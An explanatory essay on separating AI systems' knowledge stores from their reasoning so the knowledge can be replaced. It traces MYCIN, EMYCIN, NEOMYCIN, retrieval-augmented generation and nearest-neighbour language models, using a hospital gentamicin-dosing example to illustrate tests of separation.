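# Separating an AI system's knowledge base from its reasoning so that the knowledge can be replaced

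## What it means to separate knowledge from reasoning

A program that answers questions about a field such as medicine or law needs facts about the field and a procedure for getting from those facts to an answer. In some AI systems these are two distinct parts. The *knowledge store* holds the facts or rules, and may be a rule base, a document collection, a database or a table of numbers. The *reasoning component* uses the store to reach an answer. If the two are really distinct, an engineer can replace the store without rebuilding the rest of the system.

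The idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that gave specialist advice in a narrow field. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of one such program for choosing antibiotics, describes the two main parts of an expert system as a knowledge base and an inference engine. Today's language models are instead neural networks, whose training puts knowledge and skill into the same large set of numbers, so anyone who wants a replaceable knowledge base has to add one.

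In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a store by how it is accessed. Explicit memory has its own operations for finding, reading and changing what it holds, while implicit memory is a by-product of the network's computation and has no such operations. By this criterion, a table of learned numbers counts as a store if engineers can address and update it separately, even if people can't read it.

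### One assistant, two hospitals

If an assistant that answers staff questions about one hospital's drug rules is later moved to another hospital, some of the rules will differ. UK hospital trusts typically write their own prescribing guidelines to reflect regional patterns of resistance, according to *The international dimensions of antimicrobial resistance*. For *Variability in aminoglycoside dosing in intensive care units across London*, researchers telephoned pharmacists at 27 hospitals in 2015 and asked about gentamicin, an antibiotic. The most common first dose was 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but five intensive care units gave 7 mg.

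If Hospital A uses 5 mg/kg and Hospital B uses 7 mg/kg, a patient who weighs 70 kg gets 350 mg at A and 490 mg at B. The assistant's makers need to move it from A to B, show a doctor where an answer came from, and correct a single dose when the pharmacy changes it. How hard these tasks are depends almost entirely on where the assistant stores the mg/kg figure.

### Rules that a program reads

In the oldest design, the knowledge base is a list of if-then rules. One rule might be "If the drug is gentamicin and this is the first dose, then the dose per kilogram is 5 mg," and another "If the dose per kilogram and the patient's weight are available, then the dose is their product." The inference engine contains no drug facts. To find a dose, it searches for a rule that concludes with one, finds that this rule needs a weight and a dose per kilogram, and searches for rules that conclude with those.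 It prompts the user for any value that no rule supplies. This is called backward chaining, and it was MYCIN's main method.

All three jobs are easy here, at least in principle. To move to Hospital B, the makers load B's rules in place of A's. To find the source of an answer, they have the program print the rules it applied. To correct the dose, they change one number in one rule.

The separation is less clean in practice. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) looked at ten rule editors in use at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. In early systems, programmers often wrote the rules straight into the code of the patient-record system, and a revised rule could take weeks or months to reach clinicians. A separate rule store with its own editor shortened that delay considerably. Even then, many rules could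 not be reused in other systems because they relied on local drug dictionaries. For example, a program that has only Hospital B's drug codes cannot use a rule that refers to gentamicin by Hospital A's code.

### What a language model is

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a good model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". To write text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and predicts again. It can answer questions this way because answers are likely continuations of questions.

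The predictions come from a neural network, which consists of small computing units that multiply incoming numbers by *weights* and pass on the result. A large model has billions of weights or more, which are set during training. The network predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

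A language model acquires facts and skills through the same training. Two of Jurafsky and Martin's example sentences are "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Completing the first takes arithmetic and the second takes a fact about Virginia Woolf, but the training program handles them identically, and nothing in the procedure sends skills and facts to separate places. Factual knowledge does seem to sit mostly in the network's feedforward layers, but not as a list that someone could open and edit. Facts that a model can state with no outside source are called *knowledge in the weights*, or parametric knowledge. If gentamicin appears often enough in the training text, its usual dose may well be among them.

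A model can also draw on its *context window*, the text it can process at one time, which includes instructions, the question, any accompanying documents, and the answer so far. Text in the window affects the model's predictions without changing its weights. The model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, which is inconvenient for most purposes but is what a replaceable knowledge store requires.

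### Documents that a language model reads

The makers could leave Hospital A's drug handbook as ordinary text and have software look up the relevant passages for each question. The lookup step is called *retrieval*, and the whole arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation. The standard version, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, starts with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. "First dose of gentamicin" and "how much gent do we start with" share hardly any words, but their embeddings should be similar.

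The software cuts the handbook into passages and computes an embedding *d* for each one in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's embedding *q* and scores every passage by the dot product *q · d*, which it gets by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. It then puts the few highest-scoring passages into the context window, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages.

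A system can retrieve entries from a separate knowledge base without using embeddings. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a Shanghai hospital on 583 database entries taken from drug package inserts. Their software looks up each drug by its exact code and copies the drug's entry into the prompt. If it finds no match, it flags the drug for a pharmacist to review.

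Moving this kind of assistant to Hospital B means replacing the handbook and computing new embeddings, while the weights stay the same. To show the source of an answer, the assistant can display the passages it retrieved, or its makers can instruct the model to cite them. Correcting a dose means editing the text, and in the Shanghai system an update changes a single record. But the same dose may also appear in a ward leaflet, and if the pharmacy corrects only the handbook page, the knowledge base will contain both the old dose and the new one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this an inter-context conflict and lists two other kinds of knowledge conflict: context-memory conflict, in which the supplied text contradicts the weights, and intra-memory conflict, in which the weights yield different answers to different wordings of the same question.

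### Rules trained into the weights

The makers could also do without a store by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on Hospital A's rules, written out as questions and answers. Pre-training has already given the model what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "general background knowledge and capabilities". Fine-tuning has one real advantage, which is that the system can't retrieve the wrong page because it doesn't look anything up.

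The three jobs become much harder. Moving to Hospital B takes another round of training, and since training adjusts weights rather than deleting entries, the makers must then check that Hospital A's 5 mg/kg does not reappear when a question is worded differently. To correct one dose, they must train again or use specialised methods that alter selected weights, then check the neighbouring facts for damage. There is also no entry to show as the source of an answer. *ExplicitLM* (2025), which proposes adding a memory bank to language models, gives as one of its reasons that researchers cannot determine which of the facts in the weights inform a given prediction.

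*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) opens with a physician who asks an assistant for the latest treatment and gets a drug that went out of use three years earlier. An assistant whose knowledge can be updated only by retraining becomes more prone to this error each time the pharmacy changes a rule and nobody retrains the model.

### Five tests of separation

In a short demonstration at Hospital A, all three assistants might give the same correct answers. A tester would have to interfere with the store to tell them apart.

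The most direct test of separation is the *swap test*, which replaces the knowledge store with another, without retraining, to see whether the answers change to match. With Hospital B's rules loaded, the assistant should give 7 mg/kg for gentamicin and do equally well on every other rule where the hospitals differ.

In the *removal test*, the tester disconnects the store and measures how much factual knowledge remains and how much other ability is lost. An ideally separated assistant could no longer give the gentamicin dose but could still multiply 5 by 70 and understand a paragraph of English. Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model the same questions without retrieval, with offline retrieval and with online retrieval, to distinguish what the model can do from what information it had.

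The *conflict test* puts an entry in the store that contradicts the weights and records which of them the answer follows. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write computer code, describes the procedure. The tester first asks the model *M* a question *q* with no context and treats the answer, *M(q)*, as the model's parametric knowledge. Without this step, the tester would not know whether the context conflicted with the weights. The tester then supplies a context *c′* that contradicts the first answer and records whether the new answer, *M(c′, q)*, matches the weights, the context or neither. None of these labels means that the answer is correct. It is not obvious that an assistant should always follow its store, because it would then also repeat the store's errors, such as a mistyped value of 50 mg/kg.

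In the *consequence test*, an evaluator corrects one entry and checks answers that depend on it indirectly. Suppose Hospital A raises its gentamicin dose from 5 to 7 mg/kg and keeps a maximum first dose of 450 mg. The dose for a 60 kg patient should rise from 300 to 420 mg. The body weight at which the maximum starts to apply should fall from 90 kg to about 64 kg, although nobody edited an entry about that weight. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named such dependent changes ripple effects. The test is awkward to build for large stores because someone must decide which facts should change and which should not, and the paper says it is unclear how to do this automatically.

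Last, the *trace test* checks whether the entry shown as the source of an answer is the one that produced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, where the cited document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on that document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe how a citation can be correct without being faithful when a model writes its answer first and then cites whatever passage looks close enough. Faithfulness is a claim about cause, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, so reading the citation cannot settle it. The tester has to intervene, for example by changing the figure in the cited passage and asking again. If the answer is still the original 5 mg/kg, and no other passage in the prompt contains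 that figure, it came from somewhere other than those passages.

These tests measure different things, so a system can pass one and fail another. Suppose the document-reading assistant learned the figure 5 mg/kg in its original training. At Hospital A, it answers 5 and cites the handbook page, which also lists 5. The answer and the citation are both correct, but the assistant may not have used the page. If so, it fails the trace test, and no one at Hospital A has any reason to notice. It still answers 5 when the handbook is disconnected, so it fails the removal test too. But it may still pass the swap test, if it answers 7 whenever it is given a page that lists 7.

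An assistant can pass the conflict test and fail the consequence test when its store contains worked-out results. After the pharmacy changes 5 to 7, the assistant may give the new dose per kilogram correctly but then, for a 60 kg patient, retrieve an old dosing chart with 300 mg on it instead of calculating 420 mg. The rule program can list exactly which rules produced each answer, but it may still fail the swap test because Hospital B's rules use the wrong codes.

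### Two ways the separation can be incomplete

Facts can remain in the reasoning component of conventional programs as well as neural networks. Doctors calculate gentamicin doses for obese patients from a corrected weight. In the London survey, most units defined obesity as more than 20% above ideal weight, but four used 15% and three used the body mass index. A programmer who writes the 20% threshold into the dose calculator has put one hospital's rule into a component meant to work for all hospitals.

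Language models normally have this problem, and designers have to decide how much of it to tolerate. *Evolve* (2026), a design in which a small language model supplies only language and logic while the facts sit in an outside store, has a strict mode that holds the model to the retrieved text and a looser one that lets it fill gaps from its weights. A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a fact. If the handbook has a rule for "aminoglycosides", the assistant can apply it to gentamicin only if something in the system connects the two words. That connection could be treated as a medical fact, which belongs in the store, or as part of knowing what the words mean. If too much of this kind of knowledge is removed from the weights, the model can no longer understand the handbook.

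The opposite problem occurs when the knowledge base contains reasoning strategy. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this in MYCIN while trying to turn its rules into teaching material for medical students. One rule listed "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", and because the inference engine worked through conditions in order, it always considered meningitis first. The physicians had a sensible plan behind that order but recorded it only in the order itself. Some other rules existed mainly to control when further rules would run. MYCIN could therefore print the rule it was using but could not explain why it had taken up one question before another. Replacing such a rule base also replaces part of the diagnostic strategy, which isn't labelled as strategy anywhere in the rules.

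## EMYCIN: one inference program, many rule bases

The team that built MYCIN at Stanford University believed they had kept its medical knowledge separate from the procedures that reasoned with it. In the fall of 1974, team member Bill van Melle began to test that belief by replacing the medical knowledge with knowledge about car repair. How much his test covered depends on what a MYCIN rule contained and what the inference engine did with it.

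### From a rule to a conclusion

MYCIN stored each fact about a case as a triple of an attribute, an object and a value, such as "the stain of organism 1 is gram-negative". The objects were the patient, the laboratory cultures, the organisms in them and the drugs in use. MYCIN arranged these objects in a tree that recorded which organism came from which culture.

Rules connected the triples. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* prints several of the 200 rules in the 1975 version. According to one, if an organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped and grows in oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut.

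A consultation started from a single goal rule, whose first condition was that the patient had an organism requiring treatment. For each attribute, MYCIN kept a list of the rules that could supply its value, and it worked backwards through these lists. One rule concluded that an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. Another concluded that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could infer where a culture had come from, so MYCIN asked the doctor. For laboratory results, it asked first and tried to infer the value only if the doctor didn't know it.

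The program formed this chain of reasoning from the lists during the consultation; nobody had written it down beforehand. When someone added a rule, the program automatically put the rule's name on the right list and could then use it with no change to the engine or to any other rule. If people could add and remove rules one at a time, it was reasonable to hope that they could also remove all of them at once.

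Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so every rule and every stored value also had a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (proved). Suppose the stored values are "gram-negative" with a factor of 1.0, "rod" with 0.8 and "grows in oxygen" with 0.6. MYCIN uses the lowest of the three, 0.6, as the factor for the combined conditions. It multiplies this by the rule's factor, 0.8, and records "Enterobacteriaceae" with a factor of 0.48.

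Often more than one rule supports the same conclusion. Another of Shortliffe's rules gives 0.7 for streptococcus if the organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains. If all three conditions are certain, the result is 0.7. Now suppose that a second rule supports streptococcus with 0.4. Adding the two would give 1.1, which is off the scale, so MYCIN combines two positive factors *X* and *Y* like this:

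*X + Y × (1 − X) = 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82*

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 between belief and certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 is also 0.82.

These numbers are not probabilities, although they look like them. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on MYCIN, concedes that their attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed. In practice, a factor combined the strength of the evidence with the harm of failing to treat the disease. The scheme also breaks down when many weak rules apply. Ten rules of 0.4 each combine to more than 0.99, and every hypothesis then looks equally certain. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which look similar but have a firm basis in probability theory, as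 a way around many of these limitations.

Certainty factors also tied the rules to the engine. The engine treated any condition with a factor of 0.2 or less as false, mainly to save the doctor from pointless questions. The team had picked 0.2 by trial, and *Major Lessons* reports that rule authors sometimes chose their factors with that threshold in mind. Two rules that each support streptococcus with a factor of 0.1 combine to 0.19, just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would have let those two rules put streptococcus on the list of possible causes, without any change to the rule base.

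### Fifteen rules for a car horn

Van Melle wrote at the time that if MYCIN was as general as its makers claimed, it should be possible to remove its medical knowledge and "plug in knowledge about some other domain". He had a service manual for a 1975 Pontiac, which presented fault-finding mostly as decision trees. He had to understand a part of the car before he could write diagnostic rules for it, so he picked a fairly simple one, the horn circuit, and wrote fifteen rules.

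*Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* prints two of these rules. Under the first, the relay should be replaced if the horn doesn't work, the relay clicks when the driver presses the horn button, and a test lamp connected to the relay's green-wire terminal stays dark. Under the second, there is a break between the relay's black-wire terminal and the ground if the relay doesn't click and a lamp touched to that terminal lights.

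The engine worked with the new rules, but the test also revealed several places in the code where the programmers had taken shortcuts in keeping the medical knowledge separate. For example, they had occasionally used "organism" as a synonym for "cause". This does no harm in a program about infections, which are caused by organisms, but a silent horn is caused by a bad relay or a broken wire. MYCIN's programmers could have run hundreds of medical cases without noticing the problem, so a swap test is worth running even when a program works well.

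This was a mild test of swapping the knowledge base, though. The rules dealt with only one object, the horn, so the program barely used the tree of objects. Every conclusion was definite, so it did not need certainty factors. The chapter also gives no figure for how often the horn program's diagnoses were right. Still, van Melle had shown that backward chaining did not depend on medicine, and that was enough for the group to continue the work.

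### EMYCIN and the programs built on it

The group then built EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", which was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. It kept the rule interpreter, the explanation program and the tools for entering rules. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) describes it as a programming system for writing consultation programs. The group also rebuilt MYCIN on top of EMYCIN, as one knowledge base among others.

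Building a knowledge base for EMYCIN meant writing rules and also defining the objects, their attributes, the values each attribute could take, and the wording of the questions. The EMYCIN manual demonstrates this with a toy adviser for businesses. Its only rule recommends "a large computer" to any company that has a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees. When someone ran it for an organisation with an inventory problem, it reported that it was unable to make any conclusion. The engine had no business knowledge of its own, so it could not give advice on a case that the rule did not cover. This is how an ideally separated system behaves in the removal test.

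The programs that people built with EMYCIN for real fields were larger:

| Program | Field | Rules | Effort to build | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | Lung function tests | 64, later 400 | A few months for a small first version | 96% with its own expert, 89% with an outside doctor |
| SACON | Choosing a method of structural analysis | 170 | About four person-months | None reported |
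| CLOT | Blood clotting disorders | 63 | About 60 person-hours | None reported |

SACON was the most demanding swap of the three. It advised engineers on how to set up MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings and bridges behave under load. MARC had so many options that an engineer needed about a year to learn to use them all well. SACON asked about the structure's material, shape and loads, and then recommended one or more of 36 classes of analysis. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call the project a major test of whether EMYCIN was independent of any one field. They found that a medical bias remained in a few places, notably in the stock phrases EMYCIN used for questions and advice. The facilities for explanation and consultation needed no significant reprogramming. However, SACON did not need certainty factors, because its rules worked from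 worst-case estimates and drew definite conclusions. Of the horn program and these three, only the two medical ones, PUFF and CLOT, used certainty factors, so there is less evidence that this part of the engine suited other fields.

Bennett and Engelmore also recorded how long it took to fill an empty system. SACON's rules took about four hours each to formulate and enter, and an additional rule took about two. CLOT's took about one hour each, partly because the editing tools had improved. But CLOT's knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no acknowledged expert had refined it, so the 60 hours spent on CLOT produced only a prototype. Replacing the engine's knowledge took little reprogramming, but somebody still had to produce the new knowledge, which *Major Lessons* calls the critical bottleneck in building expert systems.

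PUFF is the only one of the three with a measured result. It interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The specialists there had tried for years to write their criteria as a step-by-step procedure, and found rules much easier. The team adjusted the rules on 107 past cases until the specialist who had supplied the rules was satisfied (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983, *PUFF*). They then froze the program and ran it on 144 new cases, which that specialist and a doctor from another centre interpreted separately. Two diagnoses counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one degree of severity, except that "normal" and "mild" did not count as agreeing.

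PUFF agreed with its own specialist 96% of the time and with the outside doctor 89% of the time. The two doctors agreed with each other 92% of the time. The 89% is the fairer figure because the rules were meant to reproduce the first specialist's judgement. It is only slightly below the 92% agreement between the doctors. By the time of the paper, PUFF had interpreted more than 4,000 cases, and the staff accepted about 85% of its reports without changes.

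The version of PUFF that did this work had given up much of the separation. The hospital's computer could not run EMYCIN, so the team translated the rules into BASIC procedures. The new program ran without a doctor at the keyboard, and the hospital's own staff could maintain it. But it was incompatible with the research version, and a change to one was sometimes difficult to make in the other. The separation had been most useful while the team was still working out the rules. Once the rules changed little, the hospital was willing to give it up for a program its own computer could run.

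EMYCIN also suited only some kinds of problem. According to *Major Lessons*, it worked where the answer was a choice from a fixed list and all the data described one moment. It did not suit planning or design, where a program has to assemble a solution from parts. MYCIN itself had this difficulty. Its rules worked well for identifying the organism, but choosing a combination of drugs meant comparing many alternatives at once, so the programmers wrote that step as special procedures that a few rules called. Some of MYCIN's medical knowledge was therefore outside the replaceable rule base.

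### Asking why and how

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of an answer, and MYCIN would display the rule that needed the information. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. The command HOW traced a conclusion back down to the rules or answers that had produced it.

Clancey gives an example from a meningitis case. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY displays a rule that uses this fact to decide whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second displays one that uses immunosuppression to decide whether the patient has received corticosteroids. The third displays one that treats steroids as evidence for three kinds of bacteria, including *E. coli*, with a factor of 0.4.

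These explanations pass the trace test almost by construction, because MYCIN answered WHY and HOW from its record of the rules it had called on. It produced the English text by filling in templates from the same stored rule that the engine executed. An explanation could be unhelpful, but it could only name rules that MYCIN had called on. Questions about why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion were harder, because it had no record of rules it had never tried. It had to search the rule base for rules that might have applied and then work out what had blocked them.

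TEIRESIAS, a program by Randall Davis, used these explanations to help experts correct the rules. An expert ran a case, and if a conclusion looked wrong, TEIRESIAS helped the expert trace it back to a mistaken or missing rule. The expert could then enter a correction and run the case again. In the hospital example, suppose the rule program recommends 490 mg of gentamicin for a 70 kg patient at a hospital that gives 5 mg/kg. The pharmacist asks how it got 490 and sees the rule that multiplies weight by dose per kilogram, which is correct. The pharmacist then asks how it got the dose per kilogram, finds a rule that sets it at 7 mg/kg, and changes the 7 to a 5.

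TEIRESIAS relied mostly on the expert to decide which rule was at fault. *Major Lessons* explains that when several rules link the data to a conclusion, identifying the faulty one takes considerable expertise. The team preferred this approach because experts find it easier to criticise a rule base when looking at a particular case than in the abstract. They also tried to do without the *knowledge engineer*, the specialist who turns an expert's knowledge into rules, but they describe these attempts as largely unsuccessful. Such tools were probably enough for very simple fields, but not for complicated ones.

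### Strategy inside the rules

Clancey's work on a teaching program called GUIDON led him to argue that the rules left out much of what a reader would need to understand them, even though experts could read, query and correct them. He divided the missing knowledge into *strategy* (the plan for what to consider first), *structure* (how the concepts of the field relate to one another) and *support* (why a rule is true).

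The unlabelled strategy went further than the placing of meningitis before bacterial infection. Another of Clancey's examples, a rule under which alcoholism is evidence for two kinds of bacteria, shows how little of a rule could be medical evidence. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
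5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Only the fifth condition is evidence for the conclusion. The first three set the context and also control the order in which MYCIN investigates. The fourth stops the program from asking about a child's drinking. Nothing in the rule distinguishes these purposes, so a doctor revising it could not tell which conditions expressed medical knowledge and which controlled the program.

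The order of the rules themselves was a different problem, because often no one had planned it. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. That alone could determine whether it asked about alcoholism before steroids. A student who asked why would have been looking for a medical reason that did not exist.

MYCIN's rules linked evidence directly to the names of organisms, so the program could diagnose an *E. coli* infection even though its knowledge base did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

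The clearest example of missing support is MYCIN's rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule includes only the age limit. A doctor who knows the reason can see when to break the rule, for instance when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth matter less. Clancey also describes an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a form of meningitis that people normally caught in the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to the coast. An expert who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but rules that relied on where a patient had travelled would have missed them.

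MYCIN gave good advice despite these problems. In the last of three evaluations, outside specialists disagreed with its recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own infectious disease experts. In a postscript, Clancey grants that the uniform format also helped the team build and test the program quickly when little was known about expert systems. He objected to the difficulties it causes later, when other people have to use and change the rules. The team seems to have accepted this objection. *Major Lessons* explains that they never published the rules for doctors and students because doing so "would not be a service". The rules made sense when the program ran them but were not readable as text.

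The criticism also matters for the swap test, because removing the medical rules removed the diagnostic strategy hidden in them. Anyone writing a new rule base had to work out a strategy again and put it in the new rules. A general method such as "consider common causes first" never became part of the shared engine, although it applies to horns and lungs as much as to infections.

### NEOMYCIN: the strategy as a separate part

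Davis had already tried to represent strategy separately, using *meta-rules*, rules about the order in which to use other rules. One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, favoured trying the rules about Enterobacteriaceae before those about gram-positive rods. Clancey objected that this still combines a medical fact with a strategy. The medical fact is that Enterobacteriaceae are the more likely cause of a pelvic infection, and the strategy is to consider common causes first. An author would need a new meta-rule of this kind for every infection, and the general principle would not appear in any of them.

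In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge to separate the diagnostic strategy from the medical knowledge. The strategy consists of meta-rules that contain no medical terms and are grouped into tasks such as "group and refine the hypothesis space". One meta-rule is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." The medical knowledge has labels that the meta-rules can refer to. When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up the causes labelled "unusual causes", finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and listeria, and investigates each in turn. If a disease has nothing under that label, the meta-rule does not apply.

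This makes three parts where MYCIN had two: the medical knowledge, the diagnostic strategy, and an interpreter that runs both. In principle, an engineer can replace the medical knowledge and keep the diagnostic strategy. Clancey's group later removed the medical knowledge from NEOMYCIN, as van Melle had done with MYCIN, to leave a general shell called HERACLES with a diagnostic strategy built in.

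Even so, the division was incomplete. Clancey points out that the order of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules favored alternatives at the same level of detail over more specific ones, which is itself an unstated strategy. Labels such as "cause" and "subtype" also suit diagnosis better than tasks such as design, so NEOMYCIN's strategy generalizes only to problems roughly like diagnosis.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the report version of Clancey's paper, claims that stating this knowledge explicitly makes a system easier to understand and modify. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one group's experience. The best evidence is that Clancey's team needed many hours of consultation with the people who had written MYCIN's rules to reorganise them during the conversion. If colleagues at the same university could not work out a rule's purpose from its text, a doctor new to the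 program would have had little chance of doing so.

### Keeping a rule base correct

MYCIN's designers meant each rule to be a piece of knowledge that people could understand and change on its own. Aikins and colleagues found PUFF's rules much easier to modify than knowledge embedded in program code, but changing one rule sometimes had unexpected effects on how others behaved.

A program like MYCIN works out its conclusions afresh for each case, so correcting a rule affects every conclusion that depends on it, which is what the consequence test checks. A mistaken correction spreads in the same way, and the person making it sees one rule on the screen and may not know which other rules rely on its conclusion.

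Certainty factors made the problem worse. Some of MYCIN's rule writers set each factor on its own, by asking how much the evidence strengthened the conclusion. Others chose a number consistent with the existing rules for the same conclusion, and the two groups argued over which method to use. The second method gives more consistent results, but each new number then depends on older ones, so anyone who revises an old one should reconsider the rest. The team found that MYCIN's advice was not sensitive to small differences in the factors, so rule writers did not have to worry about whether a factor should be 0.7 or 0.8.

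Overlapping rules were another source of dependence. The designers wanted several routes to each conclusion so that MYCIN could still reach it if a test result was missing. But when all the results were available, the engine could count essentially the same evidence several times. The engine didn't prevent this, so the rule writers had to compensate in the rules, for instance by merging related evidence into a single rule or lowering the rules' certainty factors.

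The meanings of terms could drift as well. Clancey describes how the "significance" of an organism came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in the sample. The rules that used the term still worked, so the program's answers did not suffer, but the next author had to write rules using a vaguer term.

The team's best solution was to put one person, called the "czar", in charge of keeping the knowledge base coherent when several experts contributed. They also had software that checked new rules against old ones for overlaps and gaps, but found that running real cases was a better test. Their knowledge base had about 450 rules and 1,000 facts in tables, and was the largest the group had worked with. XCON, the rule-based program that Digital Equipment used to configure its customers' computer orders, grew to several thousand rules, and one czar probably could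 not have kept track of how they all affected one another.

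## Nearest-neighbour language models: a replaceable store of past text

EMYCIN's users could replace a rule base with little reprogramming, but somebody had to write the new rules, and each one took one to four hours. A nearest-neighbour language model doesn't need anyone to write rules, because a program builds its store from ordinary text. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design as kNN-LM, where *k* is the number of stored entries the model consults for each prediction.

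### Building and searching the store

Before a language model predicts the next token, it turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Two texts likely to be followed by the same word tend to have similar hidden states. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". Even without knowing the title of a Dickens novel, an English speaker can tell that the same words could follow both.

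To build the store, or *datastore*, engineers run a trained model over a collection of text without changing the model's weights. At every token, they save the hidden state for the text up to that point as a key and the token that came next as its value. If Hospital B's handbook contains the sentence "The first dose of gentamicin is 7 mg/kg", one pair has the hidden state for "The first dose of gentamicin is" as its key and "7" as its value.

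When the model continues a new text, a search program finds the *k* stored keys nearest to the current hidden state. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024. Each neighbour gets a share proportional to *e* to the power −*d*, where *d* is its distance from the hidden state, so nearer neighbours get larger shares. The shares add up to 1. The store's probability for a token, *p_kNN*, is the total share of the neighbours whose value is that token. For example, if there are only three neighbours, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of "7", "7" and "5", *p_kNN* is 0.8 for "7" and 0.2 for "5".

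The last step mixes this with the model's own prediction, *p_LM*:

*p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM*

The number λ is the weight given to the store's prediction. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the store gives "7" a probability of 0.8. The model learned from text in which 5 mg/kg was the usual dose, so it gives "7" a probability of only 0.04. The combined probability of "7" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.23, nearly six times the model's own.

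That may still not be enough. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.6, the mixture for "5" is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the assistant at Hospital B keeps giving Hospital A's dose. With λ at 0.65, "7" gets 0.53 and "5" gets 0.34, so the answer changes. The outcome of a conflict test therefore depends on λ, which the engineers choose. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best when the store held the kind of text the model had learned from, and 0.65 when it held another kind.

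### From Wikipedia to books

They measured the results by *perplexity*, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It depends on the probability that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next:

*perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(correct token) )*

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10.

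The experiment that came closest to testing replacement used books. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Attaching a datastore made from other books, with no further training, lowered it to 20.47. A model trained on books from the start reached 11.89, so the datastore closed about 63% of the gap between the two models.

In another experiment, adding text to the store lowered perplexity more than training on the same text did. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, which fell to 13.73 with a datastore of 3 billion tokens. A model trained on all 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 15.17.

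A fall in perplexity does not prove that the model used stored facts, though. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) looked at models whose datastore held their own training text, and recovered 55% of the improvement with no retrieval at all, by combining two of the model's internal representations. A better check is to attach the wrong store, as Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, did with Meta's model Llama 2:

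| Datastore | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on maths textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63 | 7.90 |
| Wikipedia, news and reviews | 9.74 | 8.75 |
| Maths textbooks | 11.33 | 7.23 |

The contents clearly matter, since each store helped with its own kind of text and made predictions of the other kind worse.

### SILO: keeping risky text out of the weights

Disconnecting the datastore from a kNN-LM leaves the original model, including every fact already in its weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) wanted, for legal reasons, to keep some text only in the datastore. A developer can delete a book from a datastore but cannot feasibly remove it from a model's weights after training.

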